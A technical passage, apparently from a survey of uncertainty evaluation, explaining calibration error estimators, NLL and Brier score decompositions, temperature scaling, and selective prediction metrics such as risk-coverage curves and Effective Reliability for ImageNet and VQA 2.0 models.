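A version of ECE with squared gaps makes the link to accuracy exact. On average, the squared gap in a sample equals the true squared gap plus V/n_b, where V is the variance of confidence minus outcome within the bin. Weighting each bin by n_b/N and adding up gives

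average estimate − true binned error = (V_1 + V_2 + … + V_B) / N

for B bins, where each variance is

V = a(1 − a)(1 − 2d) + variance of the confidences in the bin

Here a is the bin's accuracy, and d is the average confidence of its right answers minus that of its wrong ones. In a narrow bin, d and the variance of the confidences are close to zero. That leaves a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.0475 at 95%. Above 50%, higher accuracy therefore lowers the score even if calibration stays the same. The sum also has one term per bin, so adding bins increases the bias.

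On test sets this large, the bias matters mainly for models that are already well calibrated. If the true gap in a bin of 3,333 answers at 50% accuracy is 0.02, the average measured gap is 0.0201, because chance rarely changes the sign of a gap that size. Wieczorek and colleagues found an ECE of 0.061 for a conventionally trained ViLT on VQA 2.0 and 0.019 for one with variational learning and sampling. Sampling bias is too small to explain that drop, but it could explain part of a difference between, say, 0.010 and 0.013 if the models also differed a lot in accuracy.

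Estimates from smaller test sets are much less reliable. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known calibration errors and checked how often a statistical test could distinguish them from perfectly calibrated ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

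Noise also complicates the VGG16 result. Splitting the 25,000 test images into 100 bins would leave 250 per bin, and a perfectly calibrated bin at 80% accuracy would typically show a gap of about 0.025 between confidence and accuracy by chance. So a score that rises with the number of bins is good evidence of hidden miscalibration only if the estimate corrects for noise.

### Equal-size bins and corrected estimates

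The usual choice is 15 bins of equal width. Many networks are highly confident most of the time, so the top bin receives most of the answers and the lower bins only a few. Equal-size bins instead have edges chosen so that every bin holds the same number of answers. This version is often called adaptive ECE.

To compare the two, Roelofs and colleagues fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten real networks. They then used the curves to generate artificial results whose true calibration error they could calculate. Equal-size bins consistently gave less biased estimates, though the advantage was smaller for ImageNet, where the confidences were more spread out. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by starting with two equal-size bins and adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that more confident answers are right more often.

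The choice of estimate can affect which recalibration method a researcher picks. Roelofs and colleagues chose among three methods for each of the ten networks. Using the standard ECE led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and using their own measure did so for seven. Neither measure led to the same choice as the best estimate for either of the two ImageNet networks.

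Other results suggest that bin placement matters most when errors are small. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report both ECE and adaptive ECE for a ResNet-50. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the conventionally trained network had an ECE of 5.54% and an adaptive ECE of 5.52%. On CIFAR-10, one of the calibration methods they tested gave an ECE of 0.86% and an adaptive ECE of 0.61%.

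A debiased estimate subtracts the error that chance would be expected to add. For squared gaps, each bin contributes

(n_b / N) × [gap² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1)]

In the table, the lowest bin has a squared gap of 0.0025, but the correction is 0.16/49 = 0.0033, so the bin's contribution is negative. A gap of 0.05 is no more than chance would typically produce with 50 answers. In the top bin, with 500 answers, the correction only reduces the squared gap from 0.0036 to 0.0034. Over the whole table, the correction reduces the square root of the average squared gap from 0.060 to 0.051.

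Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The correction divides by n_b − 1, so it can't be computed for a bin with a single answer. *h-calibration* (2025) therefore applies it only to equal-size bins. The correction also can't recover errors that cancel within a bin. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the corrected estimate was better than their own measure for perfectly calibrated models and slightly worse for realistic ones.

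### Class-wise and thresholded versions

Class-wise ECE repeats the calculation for each class's probability and averages the results. On ImageNet, most of the 1,000 probabilities for a photograph are close to zero, and these can outweigh the rest. Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) drops the probabilities below a chosen cutoff and sorts the remaining ones into bins that each hold the same number of probabilities.

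The ranking of methods by TACE can depend on the cutoff and the number of bins. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) found this in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* when they compared several ways of averaging networks on CIFAR-100, a data set of small images in 100 classes. The ranking changed even after they gave each method its best temperature.

Which of two methods is better calibrated can also depend on whether calibration is measured for top answers or for each class. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which temperature scaling calibrated top answers better than vector scaling but did worse on class-wise measures. A claim that one method is "better calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which probabilities were measured.

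### Estimates without bins

A kernel estimate replaces the bins with a moving average. To estimate the accuracy at a confidence of 0.73, it averages the outcomes of all answers, giving the most weight to those with confidences near 0.73. This avoids sharp bin edges but requires choosing a width, which determines how quickly the weights fall off. Roelofs and colleagues found that one such estimate had the lowest bias of those they compared for perfectly calibrated models and the highest for realistic ones. Smooth ECE, a later version, sets the width automatically.

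Berta and colleagues avoid both bins and kernels. For a top answer, their method works like this:

1. Fit a recalibration function on part of the test set.
2. Use it to predict whether each remaining answer's confidence is too low or too high.
3. Where it predicts "too low", take the outcome minus the confidence. Where it predicts "too high", take the confidence minus the outcome.
4. Average the results, and repeat with other parts of the test set held out.

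A wrong prediction in step 2 lowers the average, so the expected estimate is never above the true error. The function has to find only the direction of the error.

Berta and colleagues tested this on classifiers for tabular data, after replacing the real labels with ones drawn from known probabilities. With two classes, most methods that used the same answers for fitting and scoring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. But for the absolute error that ECE measures, plain ECE with 15 equal-size bins was statistically tied with the default version of the new method. The advantage was clearer for whole probability vectors, where the new method typically recovered about 70% of the true error and an existing kernel estimate was too high in 99% of trials. Those tasks had at most 26 classes, so the results may not carry over to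 ImageNet.

Distance from calibration replaces calibration error with a different quantity, the smallest average change in a model's confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated. If the confidence of every right answer drops to 0.499 and that of every wrong answer rises to 0.501, the exact calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.501, because all the answers at 0.499 are right and all those at 0.501 are wrong. But moving every confidence back by 0.001 would restore perfect calibration, so the distance is at most 0.001. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that this distance is continuous, unlike ECE.

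The exact distance depends on the inputs, so it can't be computed from the confidences and outcomes alone. Researchers can approximate it with the smooth calibration error. To compute this, they subtract each confidence from its outcome, multiply the difference by a weight between −1 and 1, and average the products, choosing the weights that make the average largest. The weight depends only on the confidence, and the weights at two confidences can differ by no more than the confidences themselves. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth error is only about 0.0005. Without the limit on how fast the weights change, the result would be the exact ECE, according to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025).

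*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes the smooth error as essentially the best available approximation to the distance. The approximation can still be loose, since the known bounds allow the largest possible distance to be as high as 0.4 when the smallest possible distance is 0.01.

### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Binning remains the most widely used approach, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026). Wieczorek and colleagues' 2025 study of VQA 2.0 reports ordinary ECE with 15 bins. Their 2026 paper on ImageNet and VQA 2.0 gives ECE in its main tables and the adaptive version in an appendix. Xie and colleagues report both measures together. *h-calibration* adds debiased estimates and the measure proposed by Roelofs and colleagues. The distance from calibration and the smooth error appear mostly in theoretical work.

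ECE may remain in use partly because no alternative is clearly better. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) finds no clear way to choose the best estimate for a finite data set, and *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) reports no consensus even on which quantity to estimate. Using ECE also allows new results to be compared with older ones, provided the bins and the scoring rule match. When differences in ECE are small, it is safer to check that the ranking stays the same with equal-size bins and with a different number of bins.

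### The same confidence for every answer

Calibration error, even when estimated accurately, does not measure whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a VQA model has an accuracy of 73.6% and reports a confidence of 0.736 for every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so both ECE and the true calibration error are zero. But right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so the model has no basis for choosing which questions to decline. Wieczorek and colleagues use a model of this kind to distinguish calibration from the ability to decline.

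Ashukha and colleagues make the related objection that researchers can't simply train a model to minimize ECE-like scores, because giving every class the same probability already minimizes them. On ImageNet, this is true of class-wise measures. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so a probability of 0.001 for every class is calibrated. It doesn't minimize ordinary ECE if the classifier's answers stay the same. A classifier with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.001 in every answer would be extremely underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.77.

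These examples show that a low ECE does not prove that a model can recognize its own mistakes. Real methods show milder forms of the same problem. When Wieczorek and colleagues tested a variationally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging two samples gave an ECE of 1.2%, compared with 3.5% for the mean network. But the two-sample average was less accurate, and it could answer only 22.2% of the images with at most 1% errors, compared with 23.7% for the mean network.

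Calibration is still worth measuring. A confidence of 0.736 gives accurate information to someone deciding whether to use the system, while a confidence of 0.95 for the same answers would mislead them. The constant model also needs labeled examples to find its accuracy, and it would become overconfident if the questions got harder. If a model's confidences vary widely and its ECE is low, a user can treat 0.9 and 0.6 as different chances of being right.

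## Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can have a calibration error of zero. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are both worse for such a model than for one whose confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. But both scores also depend on how many answers are right.

For one example, the two scores are

NLL = −log(probability of the true class)

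Brier score = (p_1 − y_1)² + (p_2 − y_2)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²

Here p_k is the probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The logarithm is natural. Researchers average both scores over the test set, and lower is better. Some papers report the log-likelihood, which is the NLL with the opposite sign, so higher is better.

The logits of 5, 3 and 1 from earlier give these scores, depending on which class is the true one:

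| True class | Its probability | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.12 | 2.14 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.02 | 4.14 | 1.73 |

NLL uses only the probability of the true class and has no upper limit, while the Brier score uses the probabilities of all classes and can't exceed 2. This makes NLL much more sensitive to wrong labels. If 1% of ImageNet images were mislabeled and the classifier gave each wrong label a probability of 0.0001, those images would add 0.09 to the NLL but at most 0.02 to the Brier score.

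Papers also scale the Brier score differently. Wieczorek and colleagues report 0.32 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ashukha and colleagues divide by the number of classes, which would turn the same result into 0.00032. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) also gives a halved version, which with two outcomes is the same as counting the error in only one of the two probabilities.

### Why honest probabilities score best

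Suppose a photograph has a 70% chance of being labeled "desk" and a 30% chance of being labeled "keyboard". A forecaster who gives "desk" a probability of 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.61. Forecasting 0.9 raises it to 0.76, and forecasting 0.5 raises it to 0.69. The expected Brier score is 0.42 for the 0.7 forecast and 0.50 for either of the others.

The same holds for any number of classes. If the true probabilities are q and the forecaster states p, then

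expected Brier score = sum of (p_k − q_k)² + sum of q_k(1 − q_k)

expected NLL = KL(q ‖ p) + entropy of q

The entropy of q is the sum of −q_k log q_k. In both equations the last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if p equals q. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked that forecasters could not "game" his score. Forecasters can game ECE by reporting their overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer.

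### Calibration and refinement

If we group the examples that received the same prediction and count their outcomes, we can split a proper score into two parts, calibration and refinement. Calibration measures how far the predictions are from the observed frequencies, and refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group.

For a single probability, such as the confidence that the top answer is right, *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the split as

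Brier score = sum over groups of (n_b / N) × [conf(b) − acc(b)]² + sum over groups of (n_b / N) × acc(b)[1 − acc(b)]

If every answer in the five-bin table used earlier to calculate ECE has its bin's average confidence, the calibration part of the Brier score is 0.004 and the refinement part is 0.164, for a total of 0.167. Calibration accounts for only about 2% of the score, even though the model has an ECE of nearly 6%. A model with the same accuracy of 68.2% that reported 0.682 for every answer would have an ECE and a calibration part of zero, but its refinement part would be 0.217, giving it a worse Brier score.

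*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes a common complaint that the Brier score conflates calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Reporting the two parts separately partly addresses this. Some papers also split the refinement part into a baseline, which is the score of the best constant forecast, minus a discrimination term (0.217 − 0.053 in the example). *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares these terms only within one data set, because the baseline depends on how common each class is. If the outcome is whether the top answer is right, the baseline is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so two models can have different baselines even when tested on the same images.

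Part of the refinement error comes from the model and part from the task. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance, but the model gives all of them 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. It would score 0.16 lower if it distinguished the two kinds of case, but the other 0.09 would remain even if the model gave the right probabilities. Recalibration can't reduce either amount, because the model gives every case the same score. Reducing the 0.16 requires a model that keeps more of the information in the input, and reducing the 0.09 requires better inputs.

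Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also point out that averaging several calibrated models generally does not produce a calibrated one. Suppose "desk" and "keyboard" are equally common, and two calibrated networks that rely on independent clues both give "desk" a probability of 0.8. Together the clues support a probability of about 0.94, but the average is still 0.8. An ensemble can therefore improve the total score while making calibration worse.

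Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that refinement error equals the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. Calibration error is the amount by which that recalibration lowers the loss. One can estimate both by fitting a temperature on held-out data and comparing the loss before and after. A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration, so some calibration error may remain in the refinement estimate.

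They used this estimate to track networks during training and found that calibration and refinement were best at different times. Stopping when the raw loss is lowest is therefore a compromise between the two. On three sets of small images, they generally got a lower final NLL by stopping instead when the loss after temperature scaling was lowest, and then applying the temperature.

### How accuracy enters the score

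Perfect calibration doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is right with probability a, always reports a confidence of a, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes. If each of those classes is equally likely to be the true one when the top answer is wrong, the model is perfectly calibrated, and its NLL is

−a × log(a) − (1 − a) × log[(1 − a) / 999]

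At 75% accuracy the NLL is about 2.29, and at 77% it is about 2.13. ECE is zero in both cases, so the whole difference of 0.16 comes from two points of accuracy. The Brier score also falls, from 0.437 to 0.407.

Real classifiers get much lower losses, because their confidence varies between images and they give most of the remaining probability to a few plausible classes. If the model spread the remaining probability evenly over only four alternatives, which always included the true class when the top answer was wrong, its NLL would be 0.91 at 75% accuracy and 0.86 at 77%. Published methods often differ by no more than this 0.05. For the ResNet-50 that Wieczorek and colleagues tested on ImageNet, NLL ranged from 0.91 for the least accurate method (76.4%) to 0.86 for the most accurate (77.5%).

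Better calibration alone can have little effect on NLL. Temperature scaling cut the mean network's ECE from 3.5% to 1.3% but its NLL only from 0.89 to 0.88. Averaging two posterior samples gave the lowest ECE of all the methods but the highest NLL.

Ashukha and colleagues compared log-likelihood with accuracy across many kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The correlation was above 0.86, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. A straight-line fit on accuracy would therefore account for at least 74% of the variation in log-likelihood before scaling and 90% after. The Brier score was also strongly correlated with log-likelihood, so reporting both adds little independent evidence. But NLL also depends on how confident the predictions are, so a badly chosen temperature can make it worse without changing any answers.

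### The calibrated log-likelihood

Ashukha and colleagues object to comparing methods by raw log-likelihood because the result depends on the temperature each network happens to have learned, and they warn that comparisons at poorly chosen temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking. In the example with four alternatives, suppose the 77% model always reports a confidence of 0.95. Its NLL is then 1.05, which is worse than the 0.91 of the calibrated 75% model. Rescaling with a single temperature would lower its confidence to 0.77 and its NLL to 0.86, putting it ahead of the 75% model.

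Ashukha and colleagues propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at the best temperature for each method. Setting aside part of the training set to find that temperature would make it unfair to compare the resulting networks with others trained on all of it. Using part of the test set avoids this problem but makes the result noisier. They therefore divide the test set at random into two halves, fit the temperature on each half, and use it to score the other. They average the results over five random divisions.

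The choice of score changed the conclusion in an experiment with ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Normally every network in an ensemble sees the same central crop of the photograph. With test-time augmentation, each one instead sees a different random crop, sometimes flipped, at no extra computing cost. This raised the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 from 79.4% to 80.6%. Before temperature scaling, however, augmentation made the log-likelihood worse. After scaling, it made the log-likelihood better for all but the smaller ensembles:

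| Networks in the ensemble | NLL after scaling, central crop | NLL after scaling, random crops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

Ashukha and colleagues trace the problem to the severe random crops conventionally used on ImageNet. The temperature had been nearly right, but it no longer was after they averaged predictions from such different views. Milder crops kept the ensemble calibrated without temperature scaling, but severe crops could give a better final result after fitting a temperature.

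The calibrated score doesn't apply to someone who downloads a classifier and has no labeled images to fit a temperature on. They receive the raw probabilities, which will be misleading if the classifier is an ensemble that needs rescaling, so raw log-likelihood is the relevant measure for them. This matters less if the developer fits the temperature before releasing the model, which is easy to do because the temperature is only one number. However, that temperature may not suit photographs unlike those used to fit it. Publishing the log-likelihood both before and after scaling would serve both kinds of user, and the difference would show how much a single temperature can improve the probabilities.

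The calibrated score also doesn't help separate uncertainty from accuracy. Differences in overall confidence are one of the main reasons log-likelihood can vary independently of accuracy. Temperature scaling removes these differences, which is probably why the correlation with accuracy rises. It also removed much of the apparent advantage of some Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ordinary single networks mostly matched dropout and an older form of variational learning once every method had its best temperature.

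### Why VQA losses are on a different scale

For mean networks, Wieczorek and colleagues report a loss of 0.89 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 2.72 for BEiT-3 base on VQA 2.0. The second figure is not three times as bad, because the two losses measure different things. The ImageNet figure is the NLL of one label under a softmax. The VQA figure adds up a separate yes-or-no loss, called binary cross-entropy, for each of the 3,129 possible answers:

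loss for one question = −sum over answers of [s_k × log(p_k) + (1 − s_k) × log(1 − p_k)]

Here p_k is the sigmoid probability of answer k and s_k is its graded VQA accuracy. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, used this kind of loss in the model that won the 2017 VQA Challenge, and found it much more effective than a softmax. Their list of candidate answers contained every correct answer that appeared more than eight times in the training set. They kept the roughly 7% of training questions that had no correct answer on the list, because these questions taught the model to give every listed answer a low score.

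Small errors add up across so many outputs. A probability of 0.001 for each of 3,129 wrong answers adds 3.13 to the loss, more than the 2.72 reported for BEiT-3. Averaging over the answers instead of summing would turn 2.72 into about 0.0009.

Graded targets also keep the loss above zero for a perfect forecaster. For the sofa whose four human answers earn 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the best possible predictions are those same numbers, but the loss is still 1.55 if all four answers are on the list. On ImageNet, a classifier that gave every official label a probability of 1 would have an NLL of zero.

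The same type of network can have very different losses on different tasks. On NLVR2, where the model decides whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true, BEiT-3 base had a loss of 0.41. A model that assigns equal probability to every answer has a loss of 0.69 on NLVR2, which has two possible answers, and 6.91 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Averaging losses over benchmarks gives some benchmarks far more weight than others. Wieczorek and colleagues average the loss over six benchmarks, and the two that use VQA 2.0 account for about 72% of the total for their variance propagation method. Comparisons within VQA 2.0 are safer if the models share an answer list and targets. ViLT's loss of 3.10 is meaningfully worse than BEiT-3's 2.72, although ViLT is also 4.6 points less accurate.

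Temperature scaling did little for either model on VQA 2.0. BEiT-3's loss stayed at 2.72, and its ECE fell only from 3.8% to 3.7%. On NLVR2, which has two possible answers, scaling cut BEiT-3's ECE from 5.9% to 1.2%. Scaling probably helped less on VQA 2.0 because one temperature has to suit thousands of outputs, nearly all for wrong answers, and the temperature that minimizes the total loss may not best calibrate the confidence of the chosen answer. A VQA loss after temperature scaling can therefore still include miscalibration that scaling would largely remove on a task with two answers.

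## Selective prediction: coverage, risk and the cost of a wrong answer

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is high enough and declines otherwise. Researchers measure coverage, which is how often the model answers, and risk, which is how often those answers are wrong. Calibration error, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score instead evaluate the confidence values themselves.

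### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for when a machine that recognizes written characters should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and d for declining, where d is less than 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The model should answer when this is less than d, which means when p is greater than 1 − d.

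If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the model should answer only when p is above 0.8. It doesn't need the exact value of p. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

It is often hard to say how bad declining to answer is compared with answering wrongly. A developer may prefer to limit the error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or to fix the share of questions answered and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as weighing wrong answers against declined questions. The rule is to answer whenever the expected error is below a threshold, which depends on the goal. With a limit on the error rate, the threshold is usually higher than the limit, because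 safer answers bring down the average. If half the questions carry no chance of error and the other half carry a 2% chance, a model can answer all of them within a 1% limit.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Whitehead et al. and Wieczorek et al. keep a single threshold and try to improve the score it is applied to.

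### Coverage and risk

A selector gives each question a score, and the model answers if the score is at or above a threshold. The simplest selector, MaxProb, uses the highest class probability. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the average error on those questions. On VQA 2.0, Whitehead and colleagues put the graded accuracy inside the risk:

risk = sum of (1 − VQA accuracy) over the answered questions / number of answered questions

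Both quantities depend only on how the selector ranks the questions, so its scores don't have to be calibrated or even lie between 0 and 1.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten answers

Suppose a VQA model gives ten answers, ranked here from most to least confident. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the model answers that question and all those above it.

| Confidence | VQA accuracy | Total error so far | Coverage | Risk |
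|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 0.92 | 1 | 0.1 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.81 | 0 | 1.1 | 60% | 18.3% |
| 0.74 | 1 | 1.1 | 70% | 15.7% |
| 0.66 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 80% | 18.8% |
| 0.52 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 90% | 24.4% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 3.2 | 100% | 32.0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. It ends at 32% because the model's overall accuracy is 68%.

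Coverage at risk (C@R) is the largest coverage at which the risk is no higher than R. Here C@1% is 20%, C@5% is 50% and C@20% is 80%. C@3% is also 50%, because the risk is above 3% at 30% coverage but falls to 3% or lower by 50% coverage as the model gives more right answers.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes risk across all thresholds, and lower is better. (Whitehead et al. and Wieczorek et al. call it AUC.) For a finite test set, it is the average of the risks in the last column. Here, that average is 0.117. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, compares AURC with that of declining in random order. Random order would give an expected risk of 0.32 at every coverage here, so its AURC would also be 0.32. Even ranking the ten answers by their true accuracy would give 0.080, because AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well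 as on the ranking.

AURC also gives high-confidence errors much more weight than low-confidence ones. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derived the weights in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. An error on the most confident of ten answers has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93, because it raises the risk at every coverage, while an error on the least confident has a weight of 1/10. The wrong answer at 0.81 has a weight of 0.65 and accounts for more than half of the 0.117.

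Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. With 50,000 images, an error on the most confident answer counts about 16 times as much as an error on an answer of median confidence. They propose dividing the total error by the number of questions asked instead of the number answered, which reduces the ratio to about 2. The change substantially altered how methods ranked on five of their six data sets. However, confident errors are the ones that matter for a system that must keep its error rate below 1%.

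Programs that compute AURC can also differ in how they handle answers with the same confidence, which often occur near 0 and 1. No threshold can separate tied answers, but *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes one program that counted each as a separate step, so the result depended on their arbitrary order. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the model could reach, which favored models with many answers tied at the highest confidence.

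### Why coverage at 1% risk is low and noisy

At a risk limit of 1%, each completely wrong answer needs 99 answers with full marks to offset it, and at 0.5% it needs 199. An answer that three annotators gave has an error of 0.1, so at the 1% limit it needs nine answers with full marks.

Wieczorek and colleagues focus on these strict limits because even a 5% error rate would be unacceptable in many applications. Looser limits also make good methods harder to tell apart. For example, BEiT-3 large, the strongest model they tested, could answer more than 98% of the VQA 2.0 questions at 20% risk.

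The disadvantage is that C@1% depends on very few errors. With MaxProb, CLIP-ViL has a C@1% of 6.83%, or about 7,260 of the 106,338 test questions, which allows a total error of about 73. If ten more of those answers counted as wrong, perhaps because of bad labels, and the least confident answers in the group had an error rate of 3%, the model would have to drop about 500 of them to get back to 1%, and its coverage would fall to 6.4%. It would have to drop that many because each one removes only 0.03 of error on average and also reduces the allowance by 0.01.

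Coverage varies more between training runs when the risk limit is stricter. Whitehead and colleagues trained CLIP-ViL ten times and applied vector scaling. C@1% averaged 12.4% with a standard deviation of 0.69 points, and C@5% averaged 36.0% with a standard deviation of 0.29 points.

The changes can be much larger when the risk curve stays close to 1% over a wide range of coverage. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) trained OFA-Base once on the VQA 2.0 training set and once with 86,138 extra questions. The extra data raised accuracy from 74.9% to 75.2% and C@5% from 45.6% to 46.2%, but C@1% rose from 3.5% to 14.9%. Each figure comes from a single run.

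Wieczorek and colleagues found their results stable only down to a risk of about 0.5% and reported none below that. They expect the instability to be worse on data sets that are smaller or have more label errors.

### Choosing the threshold

C@R uses the test answers to find the best threshold, which is impossible with a deployed system. Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but fixing the threshold beforehand makes models harder to compare. One model might answer 20% of the questions at 0.9% risk and another 23% at 1.1%, and neither would be clearly better.

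In practice, a developer would choose the threshold on validation data and keep it fixed. Whitehead and colleagues tested this with VisualBERT, another VQA model, and the test risk came within 0.26 percentage points of each target. A gap of that size is small for a target of 20% but large for a target of 1%. With a trained selector, the threshold chosen for 1% risk gave a risk of 1.22%, and the model answered 2.8 percentage points more of the questions than it could have while keeping risk at 1%.

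For OFA-Base, the large gain in C@1% from the extra training data appeared only when the threshold was chosen using the test answers. With a fixed threshold, the model trained without the extra data answered 5.3% of the test questions at a risk of 1.18%, and the model trained with it answered 4.3% at a risk of 0.82%.

A fixed threshold is less reliable when the questions change. Dancette and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and selector with thresholds set for 1% risk. On ordinary VQA 2.0 questions, the actual risk ranged from 0.72% to 1.18%. They then tested a mix in which 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, which people wrote to make VQA models fail. The risk exceeded 1% for 14 of the 15 combinations and reached 1.83% for one.

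### Guaranteeing a maximum risk

A threshold that gives 1% errors on validation data may give more on new data by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose a more cautious threshold that keeps the true error rate below a limit with high probability. Their method works like this:

1. Rank a set of labeled images by confidence.
2. Try a threshold, and count the n images above it and the e errors among them.
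3. Find the error rate b at which the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n answers would be only δ/k. Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and k is the number of thresholds to try.
4. If b is below the limit, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.

Dividing δ by k allows for the fact that trying many thresholds gives more chances of a lucky result.

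The guarantee requires a lot of data when the limit is strict. With 25,000 images, the search tries 15 thresholds. If δ is 0.001 and the model makes no errors above a threshold, step 3 becomes (1 − b)^n = 0.001/15. Certifying an error rate of 1% then takes 957 correct answers in a row, and certifying 0.5% takes 1,919.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set thresholds for a ResNet-50 on about half of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other half. With a guaranteed maximum error rate of 2%, the classifier answered 25.9% of the test images and got 1.6% of those wrong. With a maximum of 5%, it answered 48.8% and got 4.7% wrong.

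The guarantee holds only if the labeled images and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, so it would not cover the added AdVQA questions. It would also need some changes for VQA 2.0, because the calculation in step 3 applies to answers that are either right or wrong, while VQA answers can get partial credit, and because questions about the same photograph are not independent.

### Effective Reliability

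Whitehead and colleagues proposed Effective Reliability to combine coverage and errors in one number. It returns to Chow's idea of setting a cost in advance. For a cost c, each question scores

- its VQA accuracy, if the model answers and the accuracy is above 0
- −c, if the model answers and the accuracy is 0
- 0, if the model declines.

The result is the average over all questions. With the ten answers from earlier, it depends on the cost and on where the model stops:

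| Questions answered | Cost 1 | Cost 10 | Cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.48 | −1.32 | −19.32 |
| The nine most confident | 0.58 | −0.32 | −9.32 |
| The five most confident | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| All except the two that score 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Answering nine questions instead of five earns 1.9 more points in full and partial marks but adds one wrong answer, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point but not if it is 10 or 100.

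If answers are simply right or wrong, answering has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is positive when p is above c/(1 + c), which is 0.50 at a cost of 1, 0.91 at 10 and 0.99 at 100. A higher cost should therefore make the model more cautious. Whitehead and colleagues found this when they chose CLIP-ViL's MaxProb thresholds on validation data to maximize the score:

| Cost | Coverage | Risk | Effective Reliability | Effective Reliability if it answers everything |
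|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 19.8% | 54.8% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 38.5% | 5.9% | 21.9% | −153.3% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 2.8% | −2,162.8% |

Because the score includes the penalty for errors, models can be compared when their thresholds are chosen on validation data. A poor threshold lowers the score and can push it below zero, the score for declining every question. When 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, one CLIP-ViL model using MaxProb scored −4.6% with a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer.

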